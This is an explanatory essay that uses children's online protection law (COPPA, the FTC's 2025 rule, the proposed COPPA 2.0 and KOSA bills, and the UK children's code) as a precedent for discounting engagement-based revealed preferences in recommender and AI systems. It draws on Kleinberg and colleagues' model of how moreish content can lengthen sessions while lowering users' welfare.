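# Children's online protection law as a precedent for overriding revealed preferences in AI

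## What is a revealed preference, and how can a law discount one?

Children's online protection law is the body of statutes, codes and official guidance that governs how websites, apps and, more recently, chatbots may treat minors, meaning people under 18 unless a particular law sets another age. Its main instruments are the American Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), the United Kingdom's Age Appropriate Design Code, the European Union's Digital Services Act and a growing number of American state laws. Most online services treat what people do (watching, clicking, replying, coming back) as evidence of what they want, and then supply more of it. These instruments limit that inference for minors in some way.

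The inference matters for AI because developers can train a chatbot on similar evidence, such as which answers users liked, how long they kept talking and whether they returned the next day. If the law already discounts a child's clicks as evidence of what the child wants, that may be a precedent for building AI systems on something other than users' apparent preferences. The strength of that precedent depends on what the inference consists of and where it fails.

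### From choice to welfare

A revealed preference is a preference inferred from what a person chooses or does rather than from what they say. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice alone, with no reference to mental states. He wanted to remove "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences*, 2006). In the simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for someone who picks X from a menu that also contains Y. Choices must be consistent to form a stable ranking. Economists express this requirement as the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a person who picks X when Y is available must never pick Y and leave X from another menu that contains both.

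People sometimes break the axiom for good reasons. The encyclopedia gives the example of a guest who stays at a friend's house for tea rather than going home. On the next visit, the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the guest goes home even though tea is still available, because the guest has learned something about the friend from the offer. Choices therefore depend on which options are offered, and on most online services the operator decides which options users get.

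Concluding that people's choices are good for them requires a further assumption, that their revealed preferences match their normative preferences, which represent their actual interests. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) draw this distinction in *How are Preferences Revealed?* and observe that economists doing welfare analysis almost always treat the two as identical. Sometimes that is right. In their example, a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla has shown a legitimate preference, and the ice cream parlour should cater to it. The example also shows that being ten does not by itself make a choice uninformative.

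They list five conditions that make choices uninformative, for adults as well as children: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose drawbacks and benefits come at different times. At four American companies that changed the default for their retirement plans, between 25% and 43% of new employees had enrolled after six months when they had to opt in, and between 86% and 96% when they had to opt out. It is hard to say which of those figures reflects what the employees wanted. Timing can also lead the same person to reveal two opposite preferences. Someone who gives anything in the future half the weight of the present will plan to do a task that takes 4 units of effort and later brings 6 units of benefit, then refuse when the moment arrives, because the effort now counts as a full 4 and the benefit still counts as only 3.

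Beshears and colleagues were writing about savings, but their list also fits a video feed fairly well. The next clip starts unless the viewer stops it, the viewer enjoys watching tonight but is tired tomorrow, and a twelve-year-old has had little time to learn from experience.

### How clicks become a ranking

A recommender system is software that selects which posts, videos or products a user sees, and in what order. Usually, the operator (the company that provides the service) logs what each user does, and a statistical model learns from the logs to predict how likely the user is to click on each candidate item and how long they would watch it. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds the results into one score per item and shows the items with the highest scores. The operator then logs what the user does next, and the model learns from that too.

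In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) describe the standard rule for recommender systems, which is to recommend the available item with the highest engagement-based score. They say developers mostly evaluate these systems by click rates and similar measures, which also treat behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction. Because training and evaluation share this assumption, an error in it may never show up in the operator's own figures. Their example is a highly rated restaurant on the far side of town. A user who follows the recommendation, sits in traffic and leaves wishing they had gone to a nearby café still counts as a success in the visit data.

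Engagement signals are behaviour that a service records and treats as a sign of interest, such as watch time, clicks, message counts and return visits. EU guidelines use the term "implicit engagement-based signals". An explicit signal is something the user deliberately tells the service, such as a chosen topic, a survey answer or a tap on "show me less". The distinction is blurry in places, since a "like" is deliberate but operators usually count it as engagement. On a strict reading of Samuelson the distinction hardly exists, because filling in a survey is behaviour too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival view, in which an answer is a report by someone with privileged access to their own mind. A rule that ranks survey answers above watch time has to assume something like this rival view.

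### A user of two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how engagement signals can mislead even a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, because it can observe only what they do. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The host could safely refill a bowl of salad, but a guest who finishes the chips may have loved them or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

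In the model, a user meets items one after another, and two selves share control. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. This happens with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. For each item, the reflective self gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing, and gets an average value v if it is still interested. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, it gets nothing from further items but still gives up W for each one.

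A session therefore has a wanted part, averaging 1/(1 − q) items, and an unwanted part, averaging p/(1 − p) items, during which the user would rather have left. Adding the two gives the formulas for a user who visits at all:

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The term in p makes the session longer and reduces its value. Suppose W = 1 and v = 3. In the first five rows below, q stays at 0.5 and only moreishness increases. The last row has no moreishness, but the content holds the user's interest for longer.

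| Moreishness (p) | Lasting interest (q) | Expected items | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |

An operator who tunes the feed for session length will see improvement as sessions grow from two items to six, while the user's welfare falls from 4 to 0. If the operator goes slightly further, the user quits altogether, with no earlier sign in the data. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare. The two five-item rows are awkward for revealed preference because the average session length is the same in both, but a session is worth 1 to the user in one and 10 in the other.

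A moderately moreish feed can serve users better than a dull one, because moreish content is often also better content. If the value of an item rises with p, say as v = 3 + 2p, the user does best at p = 0.5, with a welfare of 5, compared with 4 for a feed with no impulsive pull. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that engagement is a decent guide to welfare when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Engagement can also mislead when no impulse is involved, as when a long series of instructional videos holds people who needed one short one.

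Explicit signals help because they carry information that session length lacks. When asked how much they meant to watch, the user in the third row answers two items on average, but they watched five. The gap of three equals p/(1 − p), so p is 0.75. But surveys yield orders of magnitude less data than logs, so Kleinberg and colleagues would use them mainly to learn where engagement can be trusted, rather than to replace it outright.

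The model is theoretical, uses no data from real users, and assumes that the reflective self holds the person's actual preferences. It also assumes that users can estimate in advance whether a visit will be worth it and stay away if it won't, which protects them considerably. Kleinberg and colleagues do not model children, but suppose a child lacks this foresight and keeps opening the app at p = 0.85. By the same formula, each visit then leaves the child worse off by about 1.7 on average, while the operator sees a loyal user with sessions of nearly eight items. This would be a reason to treat children differently even if their tastes are no worse than anyone else's.

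### Four things a rule can do to a signal

A legislator who distrusts engagement signals has four operations to choose from.

- Bar the collection of the signal, so that the operator never holds a record of the behaviour.
- Bar its use in ranking or training. The operator may keep the record for some other purpose, such as security, but may not select content or adjust a model with it.
- Remove the features that produce the signal, such as autoplay or notifications timed to bring the user back.
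- Cap the behaviour itself, with a daily limit or a night-time cut-off.

Bans on collection and on use leave the child free to watch as much as before, but change what the operator can do with the knowledge. In the model, they stop an operator from following session length up to p = 0.8. The drawback is that they also stop an operator from noticing that a particular child will happily watch anything about volcanoes. This is the salad case, where more engagement did mean more welfare.

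Removing a feature acts directly on moreishness. Kleinberg and colleagues treat autoplay as something that raises p, because it makes the reflective self less likely to regain control, and a suggested break as something that lowers it. If switching off autoplay reduced p from 0.75 to 0.5, the user in the third row would watch three items instead of five and gain 2 in welfare. The contented user in the last row would notice no difference. An unprompted return visit is also better evidence of interest than one that followed a notification, so a rule of this kind can make behaviour a better guide to what users want as well as reduce the harm.

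A cap is blunter. On the numbers above, limiting every session to two items raises the hooked user's welfare from 1 to about 2.6 but lowers the contented user's from 10 to 3.6. The cap cannot separate them, for the same reason that the operator could not. It is also the only one of the four that overrides a choice in the full sense, because it prevents the child from doing what they are trying to do. With the other three, the law either draws no conclusion from the choice or changes the conditions under which the child makes it. Anyone who cites children's law as a precedent for "overriding" preferences ought to say which of these they mean.

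### Who decides instead

A feed has to rank items somehow, so when a rule discounts the child's behaviour, the ranking has to rely more on someone else's judgement or on other evidence from the child.

A parent can decide for the child. Parents know the individual child, which no regulator does, and are already responsible for them. But a parent typically decides once, when the account opens, and the operator then makes many thousands of ranking decisions that the parent never sees.

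A designer or a regulator can decide for children by setting defaults, curating a selection or prohibiting a feature. Their decisions reach every child, including those whose parents pay no attention. But these are judgements about children in general, and a designer usually works for a company that earns more from longer sessions.

The child can also decide through a considered statement, such as picking topics from a list, asking to see less of something, or answering whether last night's session was worth it. This stays closest to the child's own wishes, but it depends on the child being able to form a view and bothering to state it, and many will not bother. Beshears and colleagues include reported preferences and active decisions among six methods for identifying people's true interests, and consider none of them ideal.

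A law that discounts a child's revealed preference because of a parent's decision or an official judgement can be criticised as paternalistic. This criticism mostly does not apply when the law relies on the child's own statement. The criticism is weaker for children than for adults, and international law has established terms for addressing it.

### The standards in the UN Convention

That vocabulary comes from the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989). The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, so COPPA and the American state laws have other legal bases. The British and European rules explicitly draw on the treaty.

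Article 3 supplies the best known standard. In all actions concerning children, "the best interests of the child shall be a primary consideration". This wording lets other considerations compete with the child's interests, whereas Article 21 makes those interests "the paramount consideration" in adoption. Article 3 is addressed to welfare institutions, courts, administrative authorities and legislatures, not to companies that run video apps, so national rules have to apply the standard to companies. In Britain the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, does so through its children's code. Its guidance accepts that a company's commercial interests may be compatible with those of children, and tells companies to give the child's best interests priority where the two conflict.

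Article 5 requires states to respect parents' responsibility to guide their child, but the guidance must be "consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". A parent's authority over what a child sees therefore shrinks as the child matures. A single age threshold fits this badly because it treats a six-year-old and a twelve-year-old alike, then changes the rules all at once on a birthday.

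Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives every child who can form views the right to express them in all matters affecting the child, and requires that those views be given due weight according to the child's age and maturity. On a natural reading, it covers what a child says, and a record of watch time does not look much like an expressed view. Article 13 still gives behaviour some protection, because it includes the freedom to seek and receive information through media of the child's choice. A rule that blocks a child from looking for something therefore needs a justification under Article 13, even if the search reveals little about the child's welfare.

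The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the treaty, applied all this to online services in *General comment No. 25* (2021), after an international consultation that included 709 children in 28 countries. General comments interpret the Convention but, unlike the treaty itself, do not bind states. Even so, in *The impact of General comment No. 25 in the UNCRC review process*, Ringmar Sylwander and Livingstone (2025) regard this one as a landmark because it recognises that children's rights apply fully in the digital age.

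The Committee supports some of the four operations more than others. It wants states to prohibit by law the commercial profiling of children based on their actual or inferred characteristics, which is a ban on use. It suggests regulating digital design that undermines children's development, and names "highly persuasive or gambling-like design features" as a risk, which points towards removing features. It is wary of restricting children's own activity. It says age ratings and similar measures for digital play should not curtail children's access to the digital environment as a whole, and that guidance for parents should favour a balance between protection and growing autonomy "over prohibition or control".

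The Committee also does not settle on one substitute for the child's behaviour. It says consent to data processing should come from the child or, depending on the child's age and capacity, from a parent. But some parents are themselves a danger to the child, and the Committee would exempt online counselling services from any parental consent requirement, partly for reasons like this. It also asks states to ensure that companies consult children when developing products and give the children's views due consideration.

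It discusses recommender systems only briefly, saying that states should ensure these systems do not place paid content with a commercial or political motive above "children's choices". The paragraph does not specify whether a click counts as a choice. An operator could cite it to defend ranking by watch time, on the grounds that children choose what they watch, while a regulator could cite it to argue that only what a child has deliberately asked for should count.

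## How does COPPA put a parent's decision in place of the child's?

COPPA leaves most decisions about a young child's data to the parent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, wrote the detailed rule, which took effect in April 2000. The latest version, the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), comes with a commentary on the public's responses to the draft. In it, the FTC explains why it dropped the only proposal aimed directly at techniques for keeping children online, so the commentary is good evidence of how far COPPA goes towards discounting engagement.

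### Getting a parent's consent

The Act protects children under 13. It covers operators whose services are directed to children, and operators of other services once they have actual knowledge that they are collecting personal information from a child. The FTC considers all the circumstances when deciding whether a service is directed to children, and the 2025 rule lists possible evidence, including marketing plans, user reviews and the ages of people on similar services. Part of a general service can also count as directed to children, which was relevant to the COPPA case over children's channels that YouTube settled in 2019.

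Suppose a company launches a drawing app for eight-year-olds and wants to store each child's name, email address and pictures. It must post a notice about its data practices online, send another to the parent, and then get verifiable parental consent before collecting or using the data. The consent method must be reasonably designed to show that the person consenting is the parent. The National Law Review lists several methods that the 2025 rule allows, including a text-message procedure, multiple-choice questions and facial recognition. The parent can later review the types of information collected, have the information deleted and stop further collection. The company also may not make a child hand over more data than an activity reasonably requires.

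None of these steps depends on what the app does to the child's attention. If the company replaced the drawing tools with a game that gives random prizes, its duties would stay the same as long as it collected the same data. With the parent's consent, it could study which prizes kept children playing longest and adjust the game accordingly. Of the four operations a rule can perform on a signal, COPPA uses a bar on collection, which a parent can lift. The bar doesn't depend on a judgement that a child's clicks are poor evidence of what the child wants, or that long sessions are bad. One of the Act's stated goals is "enhancing parental involvement in a child's online activities", and this goal would still be met if the parent were happy for the child to play the prize game for six hours.

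### What operators can do without consent

COPPA's most important exception for engagement covers persistent identifiers, which are codes, such as a number stored in a cookie, that let a service recognise the same user or device over time. An operator may collect them without asking a parent if it collects no other personal information and uses them only for "support for the internal operations" of the service. The FTC's definition lists seven permitted activities, including analysing how the service functions, personalising content and showing contextual advertising, which companies match to the page rather than to the person. The operator may not use the identifier to contact a specific individual, to "amass a profile on a specific individual" or for any purpose outside the list.

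A children's video app might personalise its feed without a parent's agreement by recognising a tablet, recording that its user watched four clips about volcanoes and offering a fifth. At some point the record of clips becomes a profile, but the definition does not specify when. COPPA therefore leaves room for a feed to follow a child's behaviour before a parent has made any decision.

Companies' inferences about a child are also hard to regulate under the Act. A consumer group asked the FTC to treat these inferences as personal information, so that parents could learn of them and delete them. The FTC agreed that such data can be sensitive but kept the existing definition, which covers information that an operator collects online from the child and combines with an identifier. It excluded inferences drawn from other sources because the statute regulates collection from children. It remains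 somewhat unclear whether the definition covers an inference such as "likes volcanoes" that the operator draws from the child's own viewing.

### The proposal on prompts

In January 2024 the FTC proposed limiting the exception further by barring operators that relied on it from using a child's data to contact that child as part of any process that would "encourage or prompt use" of the service. Push notifications were the main target. An app that recognised a child's tablet would have needed a parent's consent before sending it a message that a virtual pet was hungry.

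The proposal still relied on COPPA's usual method, parental consent. An operator with a parent's consent could have sent as many messages about the pet as it liked. At least one supporter defended the proposal by arguing that parents should decide whether their children's data is used for features that encourage engagement.

Consumer advocates, school groups and some government bodies were also in favour. They argued that engagement techniques exploit children's developmental vulnerabilities and that long periods online may harm their mental health. Some argued more narrowly that the exception was never intended to cover bringing a child back to a service. Some supporters still wanted to let educational platforms keep sending prompts.

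Most commenters opposed the proposal. Industry groups told the FTC that it went beyond the Act's objectives and the agency's powers. Others found the wording vague. One worried that it could cover a single notification a day, and several thought it might extend to any improvement in design, since people use a pleasant app more. Opponents also listed useful prompts, including homework reminders, language lessons, meditation sessions and alerts that it is a child's turn in an online game. Some industry and public interest groups argued that the restriction would burden lawful speech and might violate the First Amendment. One group pointed out that the statute requires the FTC to let operators respond more than once to a child's specific request if parents receive notice and can opt out. According to *The FTC Issues Final COPPA Rule Amendment*, a legal commentary, many critics thought the proposal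 would bring in requirements like those of the Age Appropriate Design Code, which they considered outside COPPA's scope.

The FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 in January 2025 to approve the final rule without the new limit. The agency said it left the limit out because the wording was "overly broad and would constrain beneficial prompts and notifications" as well as potentially harmful ones. It also wrote that the proposal was consistent with the Act's goals and that it shared supporters' concerns about practices that maximise children's engagement. In its announcement, the FTC said it was still concerned that push notifications and similar techniques could keep children online in ways that harm their mental health.

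### Was the proposal too broad?

The objection has some merit. The wording did not distinguish a homework reminder from an alert that a virtual pet is hungry. Verifiable consent is also inconvenient to obtain, and a small developer who relies on the exception to avoid that process might well have dropped the reminder instead of contacting every parent.

But the proposal would still have allowed useful prompts, such as homework reminders, if a parent agreed, and needing a parent's agreement is less of a burden than losing the prompts. The objection was also to the wording, which the FTC could have narrowed. In 2024 it had asked how the rule might separate techniques used solely to promote engagement from those with other functions, such as personalisation.

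The FTC received fairly usable answers to a related question, whether the exception should cover personalisation only when it is "user-driven". A coalition of state attorneys general proposed that it cover tools that let users configure layout, content or functions themselves, but not personalisation based on records of their searches, purchases and viewing. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, suggested that personalisation is user-driven when a signed-in user selects an option to see more of some type of content. These proposals are very close to the distinction between explicit signals and engagement signals. Applied to notifications, that distinction would allow a reminder the child had set, or a turn alert in a game the child had joined, without parental consent, but would require consent for the pet's notifications. A language app that prompts its users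 to practise every evening would be harder to classify, since the child did sign up to learn a language.

Most respondents opposed this distinction too. They said that "user-driven" was unclear, that personalisation by the operator can benefit children in education, and that the distinction might violate the First Amendment or exceed the FTC's authority. The FTC found their reasons persuasive and declined to make the change "at this time".

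The FTC based its decision on prompts on overbreadth and mentioned the First Amendment argument only in its summary of comments. In its decision on personalisation, it accepted the opponents' reasons as a group, including the First Amendment argument. Neither decision contains any constitutional analysis, so they are weak evidence that such a limit would be unlawful, and better evidence that the FTC found it difficult to write one under a privacy statute.

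The FTC kept Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, as a fallback. The agency wrote that it may use Section 5 against practices that encourage prolonged use and increase risks of harm to children. This lets it address harm directly, which COPPA does not, but only one company at a time. The law firm Loeb & Loeb, in *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026), reports that the FTC now appears to ask whether a service's design harms children, what causes the harm and whether the agency can address that cause. According to the firm, the answer to the last question depends mainly on whether the company made false statements or failed to be transparent about its privacy practices. If so, an operator that openly builds a feed to hold children's attention may face less risk of enforcement than one that lies about it. The firm describes the agency's enforcement up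 to June 2026 as "somewhat routine".

### What the FTC did adopt

The amended COPPA rule took effect on 23 June 2025, and operators had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. Previously, a parent could approve collection and disclosure together. The largest change is that operators now need separate verifiable parental consent before they disclose a child's personal information to third parties for targeted advertising or other purposes, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. A parent can therefore let a child use a drawing app without letting the app share the child's information with an advertising network.

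Operators may keep personal information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purpose they collected it for, and the FTC expressly ruled out keeping it indefinitely. The rule also extends the definition of personal information to biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints and facial templates, and to government-issued identifiers. Operators that rely on the internal-operations exception must explain in their online notice how they use it, and the FTC expects this to help it monitor them.

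In its commentary, the FTC does not regard giving a child's information to a third party to train or develop AI as integral to a service, so an operator needs separate parental consent to do so. An operator that trains its own model on its own users' data does not need this separate consent. It still needs ordinary parental consent to use personal information, and the retention limit still applies, but the rule gives parents no right to accept the service while refusing in-house training. Similarly, a parent can allow the app while refusing disclosure to an advertising network, but cannot insist on the app without a feed ranked by watch time.

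### How good a substitute is a parent?

Some of the conditions that make a child's choices uninformative also affect a parent's choice to approve. Privacy notices are complex, and the parent usually has little experience of the app. The request tends to arrive while a child is waiting to play. Parents with many services to approve are likely to start agreeing without reading, a problem known as consent fatigue. Separate consent for disclosure gives them more control but also one more thing to read. A commenter warned the FTC that longer notices would add burdens without benefits, while the agency agreed with others that the extra information would help parents make informed choices. Longer notices could help some parents and only burden others.

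The consent process also depends on knowing who is a child. The FTC lets mixed-audience services, which are directed to children but don't have them as their primary audience, ask visitors their age and apply COPPA only to those who say they are under 13. They must ask neutrally, without a preset age or encouragement to lie. A ten-year-old can still avoid this process by entering a false birth year, and the parent then receives no request. Some commenters wanted additional checks where operators rely on self-declared ages, but the FTC declined to require them, citing inadequate evidence on their benefits and burdens. General-audience services have even less reason to check, because the FTC's position is that they need not investigate visitors' ages, and they have no COPPA duties without actual knowledge that a user is under 13.

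Better age checks create a new problem, because an operator may have to collect personal information from a child to find out that it needed consent to collect it. In the 2025 rule, the FTC refused to make an exception for photographs used to estimate age. But according to Loeb & Loeb, the agency promised in a policy statement of 25 February 2026 not to bring COPPA cases against general or mixed-audience services that collect personal information solely to determine age. Among other conditions, those services must secure the data and delete it once they know the user's age.

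The largest gap in COPPA is its age limit. The parent's power ends on the child's thirteenth birthday and nothing in the Act replaces it, so the operator may treat the teenager's clicks like an adult's. This is difficult to defend as a judgement about capacity, because a child who cannot sensibly agree to data collection just before turning thirteen seems unlikely to be able to do so unaided a few weeks later.

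### The bills in Congress

The Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA 2.0, would extend data protection to teenagers. The Senate passed its version on 5 March 2026, according to *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Senate Passage* (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The House passed a different version on 29 June, by 267 votes to 117, as part of a package called the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act.

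The Senate bill's restrictions would cover teenagers aged 13 to 16 unless they themselves consent, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The House bill would require parental consent for 13-year-olds and create a teenage category for ages 14 to 17, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

| Who consents to data collection? | Age 12 | Age 13 | Ages 14 to 16 | Age 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA now | Parent | No COPPA consent needed | No COPPA consent needed | No COPPA consent needed |
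| Senate COPPA 2.0 | Parent | Teenager | Teenager | No COPPA consent needed |
| House COPPA 2.0 | Parent | Parent | Teenager | Teenager |

Both bills would give teenagers a say, which fits the idea of evolving capacities better than a single age cutoff does. They would also give a teenager's deliberate agreement weight that their browsing does not have. It is doubtful that a tap on a consent screen deserves that weight, for the same reasons that apply to parents.

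The House bill would also take some decisions away from parents as well as children. It would prohibit operators from using minors' personal information to target advertising at specific individuals. Bernard (2026) notes in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* that another provision in the package would ban "market or product-focused research" on users under 17 unless its only use is to improve privacy, security, transparency or safety. Depending on how regulators read it, this could cover experiments that test which version of a feed keeps teenagers on it longest.

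The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) departs further from COPPA because it concerns the design of services. The Senate's version would give platforms a duty of care to prevent and mitigate specified harms when they create design features. Those harms include eating disorders, depression and anxiety, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). A parent's consent alone would not satisfy this duty. Platforms would have to consider how a feature affects minors, the judgement that COPPA avoids.

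The House put its own version of KOSA into the KIDS Act and replaced KOSA's duty of care with a requirement for reasonable policies on a shorter list of harms. Bernard lists these harms as severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation and abuse, drugs and gambling, and financial scams. The list does not cover keeping a fourteen-year-old awake until two in the morning. The House bill does require platforms to offer time limits and a way to opt out of personalised recommendations, with the most protective settings on by default for minors. These tools would make it possible to accept a service but refuse its ranking, which COPPA does not.

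Supporters of the Senate's approach consider the House's standard too weak, while other critics say the bills go too far. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, told Roll Call that government may pursue people who use a service to cause harm but may not redesign the places where people speak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects operators who fear liability to collect more information about everyone's age, even though the House bill does not generally require age verification.

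The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously sent KOSA to the Senate floor on 5 August 2026 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The committee's package would require companies to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes this requirement as the main dispute with the House, and the chambers had not resolved it by then. Broad support in the Senate does not guarantee a law, since KOSA passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 and then died in the House (Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*).

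## What does the UK children's code say about features that keep children online?

Britain holds the company that designs an online service mainly responsible for features that keep children on it. Section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018 required the Information Commissioner to write a code of practice on the design of services children are likely to use. The ICO issued the Age Appropriate Design Code, or children's code, in August 2020 and gave companies until 2 September 2021 to conform. California enacted its own version in 2022.

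### Who has to follow the code?

*Age appropriate design* (2022), the full text of the code, explains why the ICO does not rely on parents in the way COPPA does. Parents and children may both find it difficult to make informed choices about how a service uses data, and often their only real choice is to avoid the service. The ICO therefore expects companies to make sure their use of data suits the child's age and best interests, whether or not a parent is paying attention.

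The code protects everyone under 18, including teenagers. It applies to any service that children are more likely than not to use, including most apps, games, social networks, search engines, streaming services and connected toys. It doesn't cover scheduled broadcasts or online counselling. Parliament chose the words "likely to be accessed by" because some foreign laws covered only services designed for children and missed others that children used. A company that doesn't know which of its users are children can either establish their ages, with a degree of certainty that suits the risk, or apply the code to everyone. Adults get the same protection only if the company finds it easier not to check ages.

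The code also covers what a company infers from a child's behaviour, while the FTC left the status of such inferences partly unclear under COPPA. If a company infers that a child likes volcanoes, that inference counts as the child's data even if the child never told anyone.

The code has 15 standards, which cover the child's best interests, impact assessments, age, transparency, detrimental uses of data, companies' own policies, default settings, data minimisation, data sharing, location, parental controls, profiling, nudges, connected toys, and tools for exercising data rights. A service must meet every standard that is relevant to it.

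The code is not itself law, and the ICO cannot fine a company merely for departing from it. The ICO can fine a company for breaching the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after Brexit, by up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the ICO must take the code into account when deciding whether a service has complied with data protection law, and courts must do so wherever the code is relevant. A company that ignores the code will find it harder to show that it uses children's data fairly.

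### How did engagement become a question of fairness?

Under Standard 5, companies should not use children's data in ways "shown to be detrimental to their wellbeing", or in ways that go against industry codes, other regulations or government advice. The ICO's explanation of this standard covers "strategies used to extend user engagement", including reward loops (which give users something for an action so that they repeat it), continuous scrolling, notifications and autoplay.

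The ICO's argument against these features starts from the GDPR's requirement that companies process personal data fairly. The GDPR's recitals, which explain the purpose of its rules, add that children merit specific protection and that the regulation is meant to contribute to people's wellbeing. The ICO concludes that it is unfair to use a child's data in ways that are obviously harmful to the child's health or wellbeing, or that others have shown to be harmful.

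The ICO writes that it is not an expert on children's health, so it defers to bodies that are on what counts as harmful. The government had no formal position on the effects of engagement features, but the UK's Chief Medical Officers, its most senior medical advisers, had published a commentary on screen use. They called for more research and recommended that technology companies meanwhile take a precautionary approach and "remove addictive capabilities". Given this advice, the ICO considers that "data-driven features which make it difficult for children to disengage" are likely to breach the fairness principle. Its examples are features that use personal data to exploit peer pressure or people's susceptibility to reward, anticipation and pleasure.

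This reasoning depends on how hard it is for the child to stop, so no one has to show that the child dislikes the next video. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the ICO objects to moreishness, not to lasting interest. A feed should be acceptable if it holds a child for an hour because the child loves volcanoes, but not if it does so by making it awkward to leave. Session length is the same in both cases, and the ICO offers no measure that would distinguish them.

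The ICO's companion document, *Common uses of children's data in online services* (2021), lists "loss of time" first among its harms and describes it as personalisation that leads to "excessive engagement". On this view, spending too long on an app can leave a child worse off even if it doesn't later affect their sleep or mood. The document does not define "excessive".

The code's four design instructions are more concrete:

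- Avoid using personal data to give children an incentive to stay, for example by offering personalised advantages in a game in return for extended play.
- Present the option to continue neutrally, without suggesting that children will lose out if they stop.
- Avoid features that use personal data to extend a session automatically, such as data-driven autoplay, and let the child make an active choice instead.
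- Provide tools such as a pause button that lets a child take a break without losing progress, or age-appropriate material that helps children make conscious choices about breaks.

Suppose the company behind the game that gives random prizes used data on when each child tends to quit to deliver a rare prize just before that moment. This would probably be unfair under the code. Unlike under COPPA, a parent's consent would not fix the problem, because the fairness principle applies whatever legal basis the company has for using the data. The company could still offer prizes, since the ICO allows rewards, notifications and "likes" if they do not rely on personal data, or if children can easily stop without feeling pressured or disadvantaged.

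Under the instruction on autoplay, children can still watch the next clip, but they have to choose to. A child who presses a button to play it gives the operator slightly more evidence of what they want than a child who does nothing.

### What about profiling and nudges?

Standard 12 covers profiling, which includes predicting someone's interests from their data. Social media recommender systems work this way, so this standard is the most directly relevant to ranking by behaviour. Companies must set options that use profiling to off by default unless they can show a compelling reason not to, taking account of the child's best interests. Where profiling is on, they must protect the child from its harmful effects, particularly from "being fed content that is detrimental to their health or wellbeing".

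When personalisation is off by default, a child's clicks don't shape the feed until someone explicitly turns personalisation on. But the ICO observes that many children accept the defaults they are given, so if few turn on a personalised feed, that is poor evidence that they don't want one. Low enrolment was similarly poor evidence of what employees wanted when they had to opt in to a retirement plan.

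The ICO describes privacy settings as suitable for personalisation that goes beyond a company's "core service", so a video app built around a personalised feed could argue that the feed is its core service and doesn't need such a setting. It could also argue that the alternative, a feed of whatever is most popular, would be worse for children. The second argument is better because it at least concerns the child's interests.

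Standard 13 bars companies from using nudge techniques to get children to hand over unnecessary data or weaken their privacy protections, or in ways that might lead children to lie about their age. The ICO defines these techniques as design features that lead users towards the designer's preferred choice, such as a large green "yes" beside a "no" in small print. The ban does not cover a nudge to watch one more video. Standard 5 applies to such a nudge, but only if it relies on the child's data.

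The code permits nudges that favour wellbeing, and the ICO recommends some of them. It suggests nudging children up to 12 to take breaks. From 13, it advises companies to "suggest" breaks and to present options in ways that encourage conscious decisions. Very young children get rules without explanations, while teenagers are told how a setting works and what its risks are. This graduated approach follows the UN Convention's idea of evolving capacities much more closely than COPPA's single age cutoff does.

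The ICO objects to nudges against privacy because they exploit psychological bias, but a nudge towards a break may well exploit the same bias. The nudge towards a break is acceptable, and the one against privacy is not, because of the result for the child. The code therefore depends on a view about what is good for children, and cannot be presented as merely removing manipulation so that their real preferences can emerge.

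### Acting without proof of harm

The ICO tells companies to take a precautionary approach where an official body has formally recommended one, even if the evidence is "under debate". Companies should hold off on using children's data in ways that such a body has said need more research to establish whether they are harmful.

The evidence behind the Chief Medical Officers' advice was uncertain in this way. According to the ICO's summary, they saw an association between more frequent or longer screen use and mental health problems, but it was not clear that screen use caused the problems. Unhappy children might, for instance, spend more time online. The officers also asked the technology industry to establish a voluntary code of conduct, and suggested that it might include removing addictive capabilities. The ICO made this suggestion part of the test for whether a company has broken the law.

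There is a reasonable case for precaution, because good studies of children take years, and by the time they are finished the children have grown up and the apps have changed. If data-driven autoplay turns out to be harmless, switching it off will only have made a child tap once per video. The case is weaker for personalised recommendations, where precaution could keep a curious child from seeing a great deal of good material. The argument also depends heavily on official advice, and would lose much of its legal basis if the Chief Medical Officers changed theirs.

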